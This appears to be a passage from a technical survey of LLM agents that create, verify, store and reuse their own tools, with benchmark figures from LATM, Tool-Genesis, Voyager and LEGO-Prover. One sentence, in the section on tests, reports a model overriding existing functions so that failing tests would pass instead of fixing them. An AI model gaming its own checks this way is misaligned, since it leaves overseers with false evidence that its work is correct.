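| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | Tools made by GPT-3.5 | Tools made by GPT-4 |
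|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4% | 79.7% | 88.8% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 61.6% | 99.6% | 100% | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Closing brackets | 20.4% | 92.2% | 63.6% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sorting words | 59.2% | 98.3% | 90.9% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chinese remainder problems | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 18.9% | 100% | 55.6% | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

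In LATM, GPT-3.5 using a tool written by GPT-4 beat GPT-4 alone on four of six tasks. GPT-3.5 could have written a valid tool itself for three of those four, so GPT-4 was needed as the tool maker for only the other three of the six tasks. At the time, a GPT-4 call cost more than 15 times as much as a GPT-3.5 call, so LATM could save a lot of money on a task that came up often enough.

A model can use a correct tool incorrectly. On the bracket task, GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 with the same tool (87.5% against 92.2%) because it sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the text to the function.

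LATM was poor at repairing faulty tools. Its verification step could correct the test calls but not the function, and error messages helped the maker correct its mistakes in only 2 of 60 trials. GPT-3.5 usually failed as a maker because its function worked only on the three examples it had seen. The tasks suited the method, since each had 240 test questions of a single type that one short program could solve.

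*CREATOR* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, describes a method in which the model writes a tool for every problem, so there is no step for detecting a missing capability. To separate the general method from the details of the case, the model first writes a general function, such as a solver for three equations, and then writes the code that applies it to the numbers in the question. A Python interpreter runs both pieces, and if there is an error, the model sees the message and tries again.

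The fair comparison is with a model that writes an ordinary program for each question and can also fix errors in that program. CREATOR scored higher than this model on competition mathematics (59.7% against 53.9%) and on questions about tables (94.7% against 87.3%). Qian and colleagues also wrote a starting set of problems that no existing tool or code package would solve directly, and used a language model to expand it to about 2,000. CREATOR's best score on these problems was 75.7%, with hints taken from a correct tool. Without hints it scored 63.8%, against 62.0% for ordinary programs, a gap small enough to be luck. A version that wrote the function and its application in one step scored 64.5%, so separating the two steps made no difference on these problems.

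A hint describing what the tool should do raised the score from 63.8% to 67.2%, and adding the tool's inputs and outputs raised it to 75.7%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what the tool should do and what its inputs and outputs should be.

Qian and colleagues also tested transfer, using 100 sets of three problems that shared a method but had different stories. Accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.3% when the model received a tool that had solved another problem in the set. This shows how much a good tool helps on related problems, but an agent in daily use would have to pick the good tools without an answer key.

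### Building tools from existing code

Functions that agents write from scratch tend to be small. A hospital researcher who wants to classify tissue images needs a large trained model, and an agent can't recreate one without the patient data it was trained on. But scientists often publish such models with their code, and *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns this code into tools.

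The system, ToolMaker, starts from a short description of the task, the address of a code repository and a list of inputs with example values. It works in two stages, both with GPT-4o:

1. An agent reads the repository's documentation, installs the software and downloads any models or data it needs. ToolMaker saves a snapshot of the resulting environment.
2. The agent explores the code, plans the tool and writes a Python function. ToolMaker runs it on the example values, and the model judges whether the output is plausible. If not, the agent looks for the cause and rewrites the function. Each new attempt starts from the clean snapshot, with a summary of what went wrong before.

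ToolMaker produced correct tools for 12 of 15 mostly medical tasks (80%), as measured by more than 100 unit tests, each of which runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the result. With so few tasks, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 55% to 93%. A person had also helped the agent considerably by noticing the missing capability, finding the right repository and specifying the inputs.

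### Tool-Genesis

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) is a benchmark that removes much of that help. The model gets a description of what users need and has to design and write a whole set of tools. The tools take the form of a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.

They split the work into two parts:

$$P(s, e \mid x) = P(s \mid x) \cdot P(e \mid s)$$

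Here $x$ is the request, $s$ is the interface (each tool's name, inputs and description) and $e$ is the code. The first factor is the probability that the model designs a particular interface for the request, and the second is the probability that it writes particular code for that interface. If a model gets the interface right 80% of the time and, when it does, gets the code right 50% of the time, it gets both right 40% of the time.

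In the invoice case, the request might include the fact that some suppliers bill in euros. If the interface has no field for currency, even correct code will return 500 without specifying euros or dollars. In the formula, the code depends on the request only through the interface, so any detail the interface omits is lost.

The benchmark contains 86 servers with 508 tools, 2,150 tasks and 9,441 unit tests. Xia and colleagues collected real servers from the web in August and September 2025 and removed those that wouldn't run, duplicated others or needed private credentials. A language model wrote the tasks, which take six steps and three tools on average. Three reviewers then spent two weeks checking the material by hand.

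Xia and colleagues measure the results at four levels:

1. **Basic function.** Does the server list its tools in the right format, and does it start and respond?
2. **Interface.** How closely do the tools' names and inputs match those of the original server?
3. **Correctness.** How close are the tools' outputs to the expected ones? A strict version of this score includes unusual and invalid inputs.
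4. **Usefulness.** How well does a fixed agent, running on Qwen3-14B, do the tasks with these tools, compared with the original ones?

They tested each model both in a one-shot setting, where it wrote everything in a single pass, and as an agent that worked for up to ten steps, running its code and using the results to fix it.

| Model | Setting | Servers that run | Interface match | Strict unit tests | Task success |
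|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | One-shot | 0.759 | 0.688 | 0.161 | 0.372 |
| GPT-5.1 | With feedback | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | One-shot | 0.140 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | With feedback | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | One-shot | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | With feedback | 0.964 | 0.821 | 0.180 | 0.472 |

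(These figures come from the paper's main table. Its prose gives different ones for some models, including a strict unit-test score of 0.726 for Gemini 3 Flash.)

Feedback helped most with getting the server to run. The share of Claude Haiku 3.5's servers that ran went from almost none to 96%, so most of its one-shot failures must have been fixable from an error message. Correctness improved much less. GPT-5.1's strict unit-test score rose from 0.161 to 0.246, and no model scored above 0.255. Part of GPT-5.1's gain came from having more running servers to test. If a server that doesn't start scores zero, GPT-5.1's average among the servers that ran rose only from 0.21 to 0.26.

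Half of each unit-test score measures whether the output has the right fields, and the other half measures how similar its text is to the expected answer, so the scores are not pass rates. A tool that returned the subtotal in a field called "total" would get most of the marks. Scores around 0.25 are therefore low even by this fairly generous standard.

The task-success scores need similar care. The formula in the paper's appendix divides the original tools' shortfall from a perfect score by the new tools' shortfall. For example, if the original tools earn 0.8 and the new ones 0.6, the result is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 0.5. GPT-5.1's 0.604 therefore doesn't mean that the agent solved 60.4% of the tasks. (Taken literally, the formula also gives zero whenever the original tools are perfect, so the printed version may contain a mistake.)

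The comparison also doesn't control for compute, because the version with feedback could call the model many more times. The gap might shrink if the one-shot version could write ten servers and keep the best. Even so, a model can use error messages to work out what to fix, and repeated attempts without them seem unlikely to have taken Claude Haiku 3.5 from 1% to 96%.

### Why a tool can run and still be wrong

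Python reports an error only when it can't carry out an instruction, so a tool that reads the subtotal instead of the total runs without one. Feedback from running the code therefore helps with crashes, missing packages and badly formed output, but often doesn't reveal a wrong answer. CREATOR tries again only after an error. ToolMaker asks the model whether the output looks plausible, but a subtotal usually looks plausible.

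Tools also tend to overfit the example that prompted them. To test for this, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy saved 222 tools that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and ran each on 10 to 22 new inputs for the same capability. Of these, 215 got every input wrong. Most of them did not simply crash, and the agents that made them still completed about a third of their graded tasks. In a separate trial with a Claude Sonnet model, one tool for decoding a binary file format helped the agent score 95% on its session but failed on every new input.

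A result as extreme as 215 out of 222 could mean that the tests were unfair. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy checked this with programs written by people, which passed all 16 sets of tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed one set completely in three separate runs. Still, the people who wrote those programs presumably knew what form of output the tests expected. Some of the model's tools may have done the right calculation but returned the result in the wrong form, which is a fault in the interface rather than the logic. That could be just as bad for an agent that reuses the tool later.

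These figures probably understate what the best models can now do. The newest models in Tool-Genesis are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, both from 2025, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The libraries that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for TEAL raised accuracy on new questions, which would be unlikely if nearly all of its tools were wrong. However, TEAL reran old questions to decide which tools to keep, so its gains also depended on that selection.

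## Checking a new tool before it is kept

Models write many tools that run but return wrong answers, so the quality of a tool library depends heavily on how each tool is checked before it is kept. Existing checks range from running the code once to proving it correct. Stronger checks let fewer wrong tools through, but they need extra information, such as known answers or a precise statement of what the tool should do.

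### How errors build up in a library

Suppose 60% of an agent's new tools are correct, and its check passes 95% of the correct tools and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of the library that is correct is then

$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.95}{0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.57}{0.73} \approx 78\%.$$

A program that combines three tools is sound only if all three are correct. If each tool has a 0.781 chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is $0.781^3$, or about 48%. The table shows how the result for every 100 tools the agent writes depends on the check.

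| Check | Correct tools kept | Wrong tools kept | Library correct | Three-tool program sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 60 | 40 | 60% | 22% |
| Passes 95% of correct and 40% of wrong tools | 57 | 16 | 78% | 48% |
| Passes 95% of correct and 5% of wrong tools | 57 | 2 | 97% | 90% |
| Passes 50% of correct and 5% of wrong tools | 30 | 2 | 94% | 82% |

Rejecting wrong tools matters more than keeping every correct one. A check that rejects half the correct tools can still produce a reliable library, although the agent has to write more tools to fill it.

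Even a strict check can leave a library with mostly wrong tools if the agent rarely writes correct ones. If 3% of new tools are correct, roughly the highest rate consistent with Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's results, a check that accepts 95% of the correct tools and 5% of the wrong ones produces a library in which only 37% of tools are correct.

### Checks that need no known answers

The weakest check is that the tool runs without an error. In *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL*, Chuang, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 14 correct functions for analysing tables of payments and made 138 buggy variants, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. Of the variants, 129 (93%) ran without an error. A check that passes 93% of wrong tools and every correct one would make the library in the example 62% correct, compared with 60% with no check.

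*MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own tools for spotting faked medical images. An audit found that 7% of its tools compared pixel values on a scale of 0 to 255 with thresholds meant for a scale of 0 to 1, and 7% returned "fake" whenever an internal error occurred. Neither fault stops a tool from running. But ten of the eleven versions of the agent lost accuracy when the researchers switched off the tools, so a library with some bad tools can still be useful.

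A second check is whether repeated answers agree. Running the same tool twice adds nothing, because ordinary code gives the same output for the same input. This check also passed 129 of the 138 variants. Having a model write the tool several times and comparing the results is more useful, but this misses any mistake the model makes every time. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently, and that share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

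The agent can also ask a model to judge the code. *ToolSmith* first runs each new tool in a sandbox, then has a model score it from 0 to 5 on its use of parameters, the generality of its description, its handling of unusual inputs and its fit to the task. A rejected tool goes back to the tool maker with the reason. Much of the score concerns reusability, so a neat, general function that wrongly returns the subtotal might still score well.

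Chuang and colleagues had the model that wrote the functions judge them, taking the majority of five verdicts. This judge rejected all 138 buggy variants, but also 2 of the 14 correct functions, because their descriptions did not quite match their code. Chuang and colleagues call the judge unusable, partly because nobody can recheck its verdict the way they can rerun a test. The error rates alone don't justify that conclusion, since Chuang and colleagues' own method rejected one correct function. But the judge's task was easy, because the functions were short and came with a description of what they should do. A judge that has never seen a supplier's invoices can't tell from the code whether the amount due is on the line the tool reads.

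### Tests, labelled cases and proofs

Agents often write their own tests for a new tool. If an agent mistakes the subtotal for the amount due, it will write both a tool that returns the subtotal and a test that expects it.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how bugs in code affect the tests that models write for it. They used 318 Java methods from real projects, each in a buggy and a corrected version, and asked eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, to write tests for the methods. When a model was given the buggy version, 3.84% of its tests required the buggy behaviour, compared with 0.46% when it was given the corrected one. Only 2.98% of its tests exposed the bug, compared with 8.51%. On average, a model given the buggy code wrote at least one test that exposed the bug for 45 of the 318 methods. The models that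 wrote the most useful tests from correct code were also the most easily misled by buggy code.

Hiding the code from the model that writes the tests helps expose bugs. Zhao and colleagues had each model describe what the method was meant to do and then write tests from the description alone. These tests exposed the bug in 73 methods on average, compared with only 52 when the model had both the description and the buggy code. A tool-writing agent could probably do better by writing its tests from the user's request, before it writes the tool.

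In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests written by models caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing tests written by people caught 17.2%. But the models worked with retrieved context and wrote tests for code with a known fault, which is easier than checking a new tool that may not have one.

Bad tests can also reject correct tools. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about 40–50% of generated tests were usable. In several cases, the model responded to errors by writing new classes that overrode existing functions instead of correcting the tests, which is close to an agent cheating on its own evaluation.

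A new tool can be tested on labelled cases that the agent did not write, so that the expected answers don't come from the agent, though these cases may cover too few of the tool's uses. *ToolLibGen* (2025) describes a system that checks a tool by having a model use it on the question the tool was written for. This removes tools that don't help at all, but a tool that works only on that question will pass.

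Even 200 test cases can miss many faulty programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write a program from a specification to decide whether to launch a missile. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed all 200 acceptance cases, but 21 of those 48 failed at least once on a million further inputs. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1%, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random cases.

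A tool that is wrong on a fraction $f$ of inputs passes $n$ random cases with probability $(1-f)^n$. The office needs 29 labelled invoices to let through at most 5% of tools that are wrong one time in ten, and 299 for tools that are wrong one time in a hundred. Deliberately including credit notes, foreign currencies and bad scans would find many faults sooner. Labelled cases from production are especially useful because they resemble the agent's real work.

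The strongest check is a formal proof that the tool meets its specification for all possible inputs. A proof checker, such as Lean, verifies every step. A wrong tool can then pass only if the specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, a sorting function that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in order", so the specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Some tools can't be checked this way, because nobody can write a complete specification of, for example, where every supplier will print the amount due on an invoice. A proof also doesn't make a tool useful, and agents may not use even the lemmas that a proof checker has verified.

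### Voyager

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, reported an early success with the full loop. Voyager plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into better equipment. It ran on GPT-4, whose weights stayed fixed, and worked like this:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as "Mine 3 wood logs". Its prompt lists the agent's possessions and surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed, and asks for something new that is not too hard. This is the automatic curriculum.
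2. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task. It can call ready-made functions for actions such as mining and crafting, and it sees the five most relevant skills from the library.
3. The harness runs the program in the game. It returns any code errors, along with game messages such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks".
4. A second copy of GPT-4 receives the task and the agent's state, decides whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction. This step is self-verification.
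5. After a success, the program enters the library with a written description, which the harness uses to find it later. After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another task and may return to this one.

Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. The table shows how many rounds Voyager needed to make each level of tool in the game, averaged over three runs.

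| Agent | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

The AutoGPT row is for a version that Wang and colleagues adapted for Minecraft, which had no curriculum or self-verification. Voyager kept most of its lead over AutoGPT without the skill library, so saved skills can't have been the main cause of that lead. The library mattered more later, when Voyager without it tended to level off.

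Wang and colleagues also put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without its library, it succeeded in 11 but needed about 50% more rounds. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. These results suggest that the library can be reused for new tasks, though there were only three attempts per task.

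Removing or replacing other parts of the agent had a larger effect. A random curriculum cut the number of items found by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent could do them. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found less than a fifth as many items. Removing self-verification cut the number by 73%, but this doesn't measure the value of the admission check alone, because the agent also lost the suggestions for fixing failed programs and spent four rounds on every task, even if the first program had worked.

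Minecraft gives unusually clear feedback. Its recipes are fixed, a failed attempt often produces a message naming the missing material, and a successful one usually leaves an item in the inventory. Wang and colleagues also kept out tasks that the agent couldn't verify, though an office can't restrict its work to what is easy to check. In the curriculum prompt, they prohibited building, placing, planting and trading, since checking these could require looking at the screen.

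Self-verification still made mistakes. It sometimes did not count a spider's string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had killed a spider. It could also pass a program that did nothing, because it checked only the final state. For example, an agent that already had four logs would seem to have completed "Mine 3 wood logs".

Passing one attempt also doesn't show that a skill works from other starting points. One of the library skills printed in the paper, `craftWoodenPlanks`, looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if there is none. It then uses the result of the original search, which found nothing, so it tries to craft an item that doesn't exist. The skill works if the agent already has a log, as it presumably did when the skill passed.

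### An agent that extends its own query language

Chuang and colleagues at PayPal wanted an agent to give exact answers to questions about a merchant's payments without an answer key. The agent writes each answer as an expression in a small query language, such as `sum(amounts)` for total sales. One version starts with nine operations, including sum, mean and maximum. These can't answer "How much did my top buyer spend?" because none of them adds up payments separately for each buyer.

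The agent finds such gaps by proposing questions a merchant might ask and counting the missing operations those questions would need. Its fixed open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then writes a new operation, `per_group_sum`, which returns one total per buyer. The expression `max(per_group_sum(buyer_ids, amounts))` answers the question.

Before it enters the language, a new operation has to pass two main checks:

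- The model writes a second version in a different style. Both versions must give the same results on 63 synthetic merchants and on awkward inputs, such as empty lists, missing values and payments in reverse order.
- The operation must obey a conservation law that links it to operations the agent already trusts. If one buyer pays $10 and $20 and another pays $5, the totals per buyer are $30 and $5, and they must add up to overall sales of $35. A version that drops the last payment breaks this law.

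As a final check, the agent answers each newly possible question twice, the second time from the question alone, and keeps the question only if the two answers match for every merchant. After two rounds of adding operations, it could answer 336 types of question, up from 10. In a control run without new operations, the agent still found new questions, but none that used totals or counts per group.

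To test the two checks, Chuang and colleagues applied them to the 138 buggy variants:

| Check | Buggy variants admitted | Correct functions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second version | 0 of 138 | 0 of 14 |
| Second version with the same bug | 129 of 138 | 0 of 14 |
| Conservation law alone | 10 of 138 | 1 of 14 |
| Both checks, independent second version | 0 of 138 | 1 of 14 |
| Both checks, same bug in both versions | 10 of 138 | 1 of 14 |

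Keeping functions whose pattern of use recurs, which is a common way to build a library, would have admitted 101 of the 138.

The perfect score came from an easy test. Chuang and colleagues discarded any variant that matched the original on all their test inputs and compared the rest with a correct second version, so nearly every remaining variant was bound to disagree with it. A more informative test used two versions with the same bug, which only the conservation law could catch, and the check admitted 10 of 138 wrong tools. At that 7% rate, about 95% of the tools in the earlier example's library would still be correct, and a three-tool program would be sound 86% of the time.

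How often a real agent comes near that worse case depends on how often its model repeats a mistake. Ron and colleagues found 429 inputs on which at least two of their 48 programs failed, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, so a second or third version is worth having even if its errors are not independent.

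Shared misreadings probably affected the PayPal agent too, and a conservation law can't detect a correct calculation that answers the wrong question. Three members of the project team reviewed 150 of the agent's questions and judged that 89% of the expressions computed what the question asked. The figure was 84% for questions that used new operations.

The method suits table arithmetic because the answers are exact numbers, so any real disagreement between versions means that at least one is wrong. The agent can also test thousands of inputs with little compute. The operations can access only the table, so they give the same result every time. The agent can also check totals and counts by confirming that the parts add up to the whole.

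### Where no conservation law exists

The operation the PayPal agent needed most often was finding the most common value in a list, such as the country most buyers come from. Chuang and colleagues say the agent can never add it, because there is no total that the result must match. But a program could check that the answer appears in the list as many times as the largest group count. The agent would have to come up with that rule and be able to express it in its language. Models sometimes choose the wrong rule. In one case, the model wrote a correct function for the average payment per buyer but paired it with the false rule that these averages add up to total sales, so the check rejected the function.

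Many other tools have properties like this. On most invoices the net amount plus tax equals the total, so checking that sum would expose a tool that returns the subtotal instead of the total, unless the tax is zero. An agent can test a file converter by converting a file, converting it back and comparing the result with the original. An image classifier should usually give the same answer for a slightly cropped copy of a picture.

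Such rules exclude some errors but not all. Chuang and colleagues wrote faulty operations that calculated the right totals but assigned them to the wrong buyers, and these passed both checks. The error is harmless in their query language because no query can retrieve a particular buyer's total. But an office that paid its suppliers from such a list would send companies money owed to others.

The checks also ignore a tool's name and description, which an agent later relies on to choose tools. Reviewers judged the name and description accurate for only 81% of the new operations. On a set of accounting data, the agent admitted an operation called `mode`, the statistical term for the most common value. By the paper's own argument, no operation that computes the mode should be able to pass the checks, so this one may well calculate something else.

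Some tools, such as one that summarises contracts, have no useful property to check, and two correct versions could reasonably give different answers. That leaves labelled cases and expert review. *ToolUniverse* (2025), a platform of scientific tools, combines them by testing each tool on sample inputs and then having an expert review it. If the tool comes from a published method, the expert confirms that it reproduces the published behaviour on reference inputs. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026) describes a community library in which a person also makes the final decision, informed by automatic scans, tests and an optional opinion from a model that never sees the source code.

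Expert review is slow, and the total time it takes grows with every tool the agent writes. If each review takes ten minutes, an office could review 40 new tools a month, but not 4,000. With 4,000, it would need automatic checks to remove most of the bad tools before expert review, or a rule that the agent may build a tool only when the same need has come up several times.

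## Storing and reusing tools, and what they cost

A saved tool is worth making only if the agent can find it later and uses it often enough to justify the compute spent on making it. In three well-known systems, agents either rarely reuse the tools they save or gain little from doing so, and a plain model given the same amount of compute usually does as well. Some newer agents do reuse their tools and benefit from them, but the studies of those agents leave out some of the compute used to build the tool library.

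### Finding a tool again

The simplest way to make a library available is to put all of it in the model's prompt. This works for a dozen short functions, but the model has to process them all each time, even if the task needs none.

Listing skills in the prompt uses fewer tokens than including their full text. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (Hu, Liang and Zhu, 2026) describes an agent that operates desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP. The harness puts only the names and descriptions of the agent's skills in the prompt, and the agent calls `get_skill` to read one in full. At Anthropic's figure of about 50 tokens per summary, the agent's final 27 GIMP skills would take up about 1,350 tokens, and a library of 1,000 skills would take up about 50,000.

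Large libraries therefore need a search. The harness converts the text of each tool into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives the model only the tools whose embeddings are closest to the task's. Voyager searches its library this way. The model doesn't see the other tools, so it can't use one that the search misses.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of searching. Their agent, SAGE, carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo, grouped into scenarios of three similar tasks each.

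| Skills the agent receives | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Those from the same scenario, using the benchmark's labels | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| Those from the past request with the most similar wording | 72.0% | 60.1% |
| Those from the past request with the most similar meaning | 69.6% | 59.5% |
| Those whose own text best matches the new request | 66.3% | 56.0% |
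| None | 71.4% | 54.8% |

An agent in daily use has no scenario labels, so it would need another way to find relevant skills. Matching the wording of requests worked almost as well as using the labels, but the AppWorld benchmark makes this easy because requests in the same scenario share a structure and are sometimes identical. When skills were retrieved by searching for them directly, the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with no skills. Wang and colleagues suggest that identifying a useful function takes more than finding similar text.

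Vague names and descriptions make it even harder for a model to choose the right tool. *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, a study of three library-building systems, reports that one of them, AgentOptimizer, used tools including `solve_math_problem`, `solve_math_problem_fixed`, `evaluate_math_problem` and `solve_task_with_sympy` in a single run on geometry problems. A model can't tell from these names which one it needs.

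### Versions, duplicates and deletion

An agent that stores tools also needs a way to decide when to change or remove them. In the GIMP agent, a model reviews up to five recent attempts at each task and proposes to create, edit or delete a skill, or to leave the library alone. The harness rejects a new skill if its name is already taken, and an edit if it is too long. It saves each accepted change, along with the task that prompted it, in Git, which keeps all earlier versions.

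The agent works from a frozen copy of the library during each round of tasks, and changes take effect only in the next round. This lets a researcher tell which version of a skill the agent had when it succeeded or failed. But the harness doesn't merge similar skills or automatically undo harmful edits. Its duplicate check compares only names, so it would accept `read_bill` alongside `read_invoice`.

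Near-copies of a tool waste space in search results. If the harness returns five tools and four are versions of the same invoice reader, the agent sees only one other tool. For one problem, LEGO-Prover, a system that saves small mathematical results, retrieved two entries called `power_computation` that both proved $k^{12} = (k^6)^2$, and the finished proof used neither.

Old versions of tools also accumulate. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that write programs to control robots. Newer versions had replaced between 96 and 133 of the skills in each library. For the hardest group of tasks, Claude Opus 5 built libraries of more than 300 skills, but a typical finished program used five of them. Keeping old versions is useful in case a new one is worse, but searches for a tool should normally ignore them.

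TroVE, which writes Python functions for maths and table questions, regularly deletes functions it rarely uses. This keeps the library small, but frequency of use is a poor guide to quality. An office might use a correct tax-return tool only once a year, but use a faulty invoice reader that returns subtotals instead of totals every month.

Deleting a tool can also break other tools that call it. SAGE's prompt avoids this by forbidding skills to call one another. The agent can then remove any skill safely, but it can't build larger skills out of smaller ones, so it has to repeat shared steps in each skill.

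### LEGO-Prover, TroVE and AgentOptimizer

Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, tested whether the gains reported for three systems, all of which use a fixed model, came from their libraries. The study extends a 2024 workshop paper that found little direct reuse in LEGO-Prover and TroVE.

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in English into formal proofs that a program called Isabelle can check. It has two parts, which run at the same time and share a library of lemmas, or smaller results that help to prove larger ones:

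1. The prover breaks an English proof into steps and requests lemmas that might help. It then retrieves lemmas from the library and writes the formal proof.
2. The evolver proves the requested lemmas and tries to make existing ones more general, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables.

Isabelle checks every lemma, so wrong tools can't explain a failure to benefit from the library.

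TroVE makes 15 attempts at each question. In five it answers directly, in five it can use functions from its library, and in five it writes a new function and uses it. It then picks the answer by majority vote and adds new functions from successful attempts to the library.

AgentOptimizer builds its library in advance. A model repeatedly adds, revises and deletes functions to improve an agent's results on 20 training problems. The agent then receives the functions as tools for 80 other problems.

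All three originally reported substantial gains. LEGO-Prover raised the share of competition problems solved from 39.3% to 50%, TroVE raised accuracy on one set of table questions from 36% to 47%, and AgentOptimizer raised accuracy on precalculus problems from 53.8% to 62.5%.

### How much of the library the agents reuse

A tool can help with the problem that prompted it without ever being useful again. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore counted a lemma as reused only if it appeared in at least two proofs. They ran LEGO-Prover with five models and looked at the 1,583 lemmas that the prover had received before a successful attempt. Of these, 346 appeared by name in at least one proof, but only four did so in more than one, and one of those four was the identity $5x + 4 = 5x + 4$.

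Only one lemma, the useful identity $a^{mn} = (a^m)^n$, appeared word for word in a second proof. The results were similar in the original developers' own logs, where six of 1,233 lemmas were reused by name.

The prover might instead have used old lemmas as models for new ones. To test for this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of a lemma $L$ reappears in a proof $P$:

$$\text{soft\_use}(L, P) = \frac{|\text{LCS}(L, P)|}{|L|}$$

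LCS stands for longest common subsequence, here the longest series of words and symbols that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If a lemma has 50 words and symbols and 40 of them appear in the proof in the same order, it scores 0.8. A score of 1 means the whole lemma is there. Extra text in the proof doesn't lower the score, because a proof should contain more than one lemma. Ignoring extra text probably makes short lemmas score too high, since their few symbols are more likely to appear by chance.

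One lemma scored 0.96. It stated that

$$\prod_{k<n}\left(2^{2^k} + 3^{2^k}\right) = 3^{2^n} - 2^{2^n},$$

which almost solves a competition problem that asks for this product with $n = 7$. It is hard to imagine many other problems that need it.

In general, the share of solved problems that had a lemma in common with another problem fell close to zero at a score of 0.7. It reached zero at a score where 30–40% of solved problems still used some lemma. This measure would miss a lemma that the prover had thoroughly reworded, so the researchers also used embeddings to compare the meanings of lemmas and proofs. A typical lemma was close to one proof and much less close to the next closest.

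TroVE reused its functions, but most were trivial. One random sample contained an integer division function, an `is_multiple_of_12` function, and an incorrect `is_cube` function that tests whether $x^3 = x$. On geometry and intermediate algebra, TroVE saved no functions in any run.

AgentOptimizer came closest to the intended behaviour. In three runs on geometry with GPT-4o, it solved 154 of 240 problems and used saved tools 44 times. But its tools were often thin wrappers around a standard Python algebra library, and the agent it was compared with could use that library directly because it could run Python.

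### The equal-compute comparison

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then compared each system with a simpler one on the same budget. They measured the budget by the developer's price for input and output tokens for commercial models, and by the total number of tokens for open models. In the original tests, LEGO-Prover and the simpler system made the same number of attempts at each problem. This comparison left out the evolver, which by default runs eight processes, while the prover runs three.

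LEGO-Prover is compared with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system that writes formal proofs without a library. The table gives the share of problems solved, and its last column compares the cost of LEGO-Prover's full run with that of Draft-Sketch-Prove.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, similar cost | LEGO-Prover, full run | Cost of full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 23.8% | 29.3% | 5 times |
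| o3-mini | 19.4% | 15.3% | 27.8% | 13 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 15.3% | 30.6% | 16 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9% | 17.5% | 25.8% | 6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 15.7% | 29.0% | 6 times |

The full run solved more problems than Draft-Sketch-Prove with four of the five models, which is why LEGO-Prover looked successful. At similar cost, it did so clearly only with Llama 3.1. (The first three models worked on subsets of 10% or 20% of the 244 problems, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.)

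Cutting LEGO-Prover's budget could be unfair, because a library might need time to become useful. The researchers therefore also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, to bring its budget closer to LEGO-Prover's. Draft-Sketch-Prove generally matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout, again except with Llama 3.1, and even there the extra budget closed more than half of the gap. They couldn't afford to finish this test with o3-mini.

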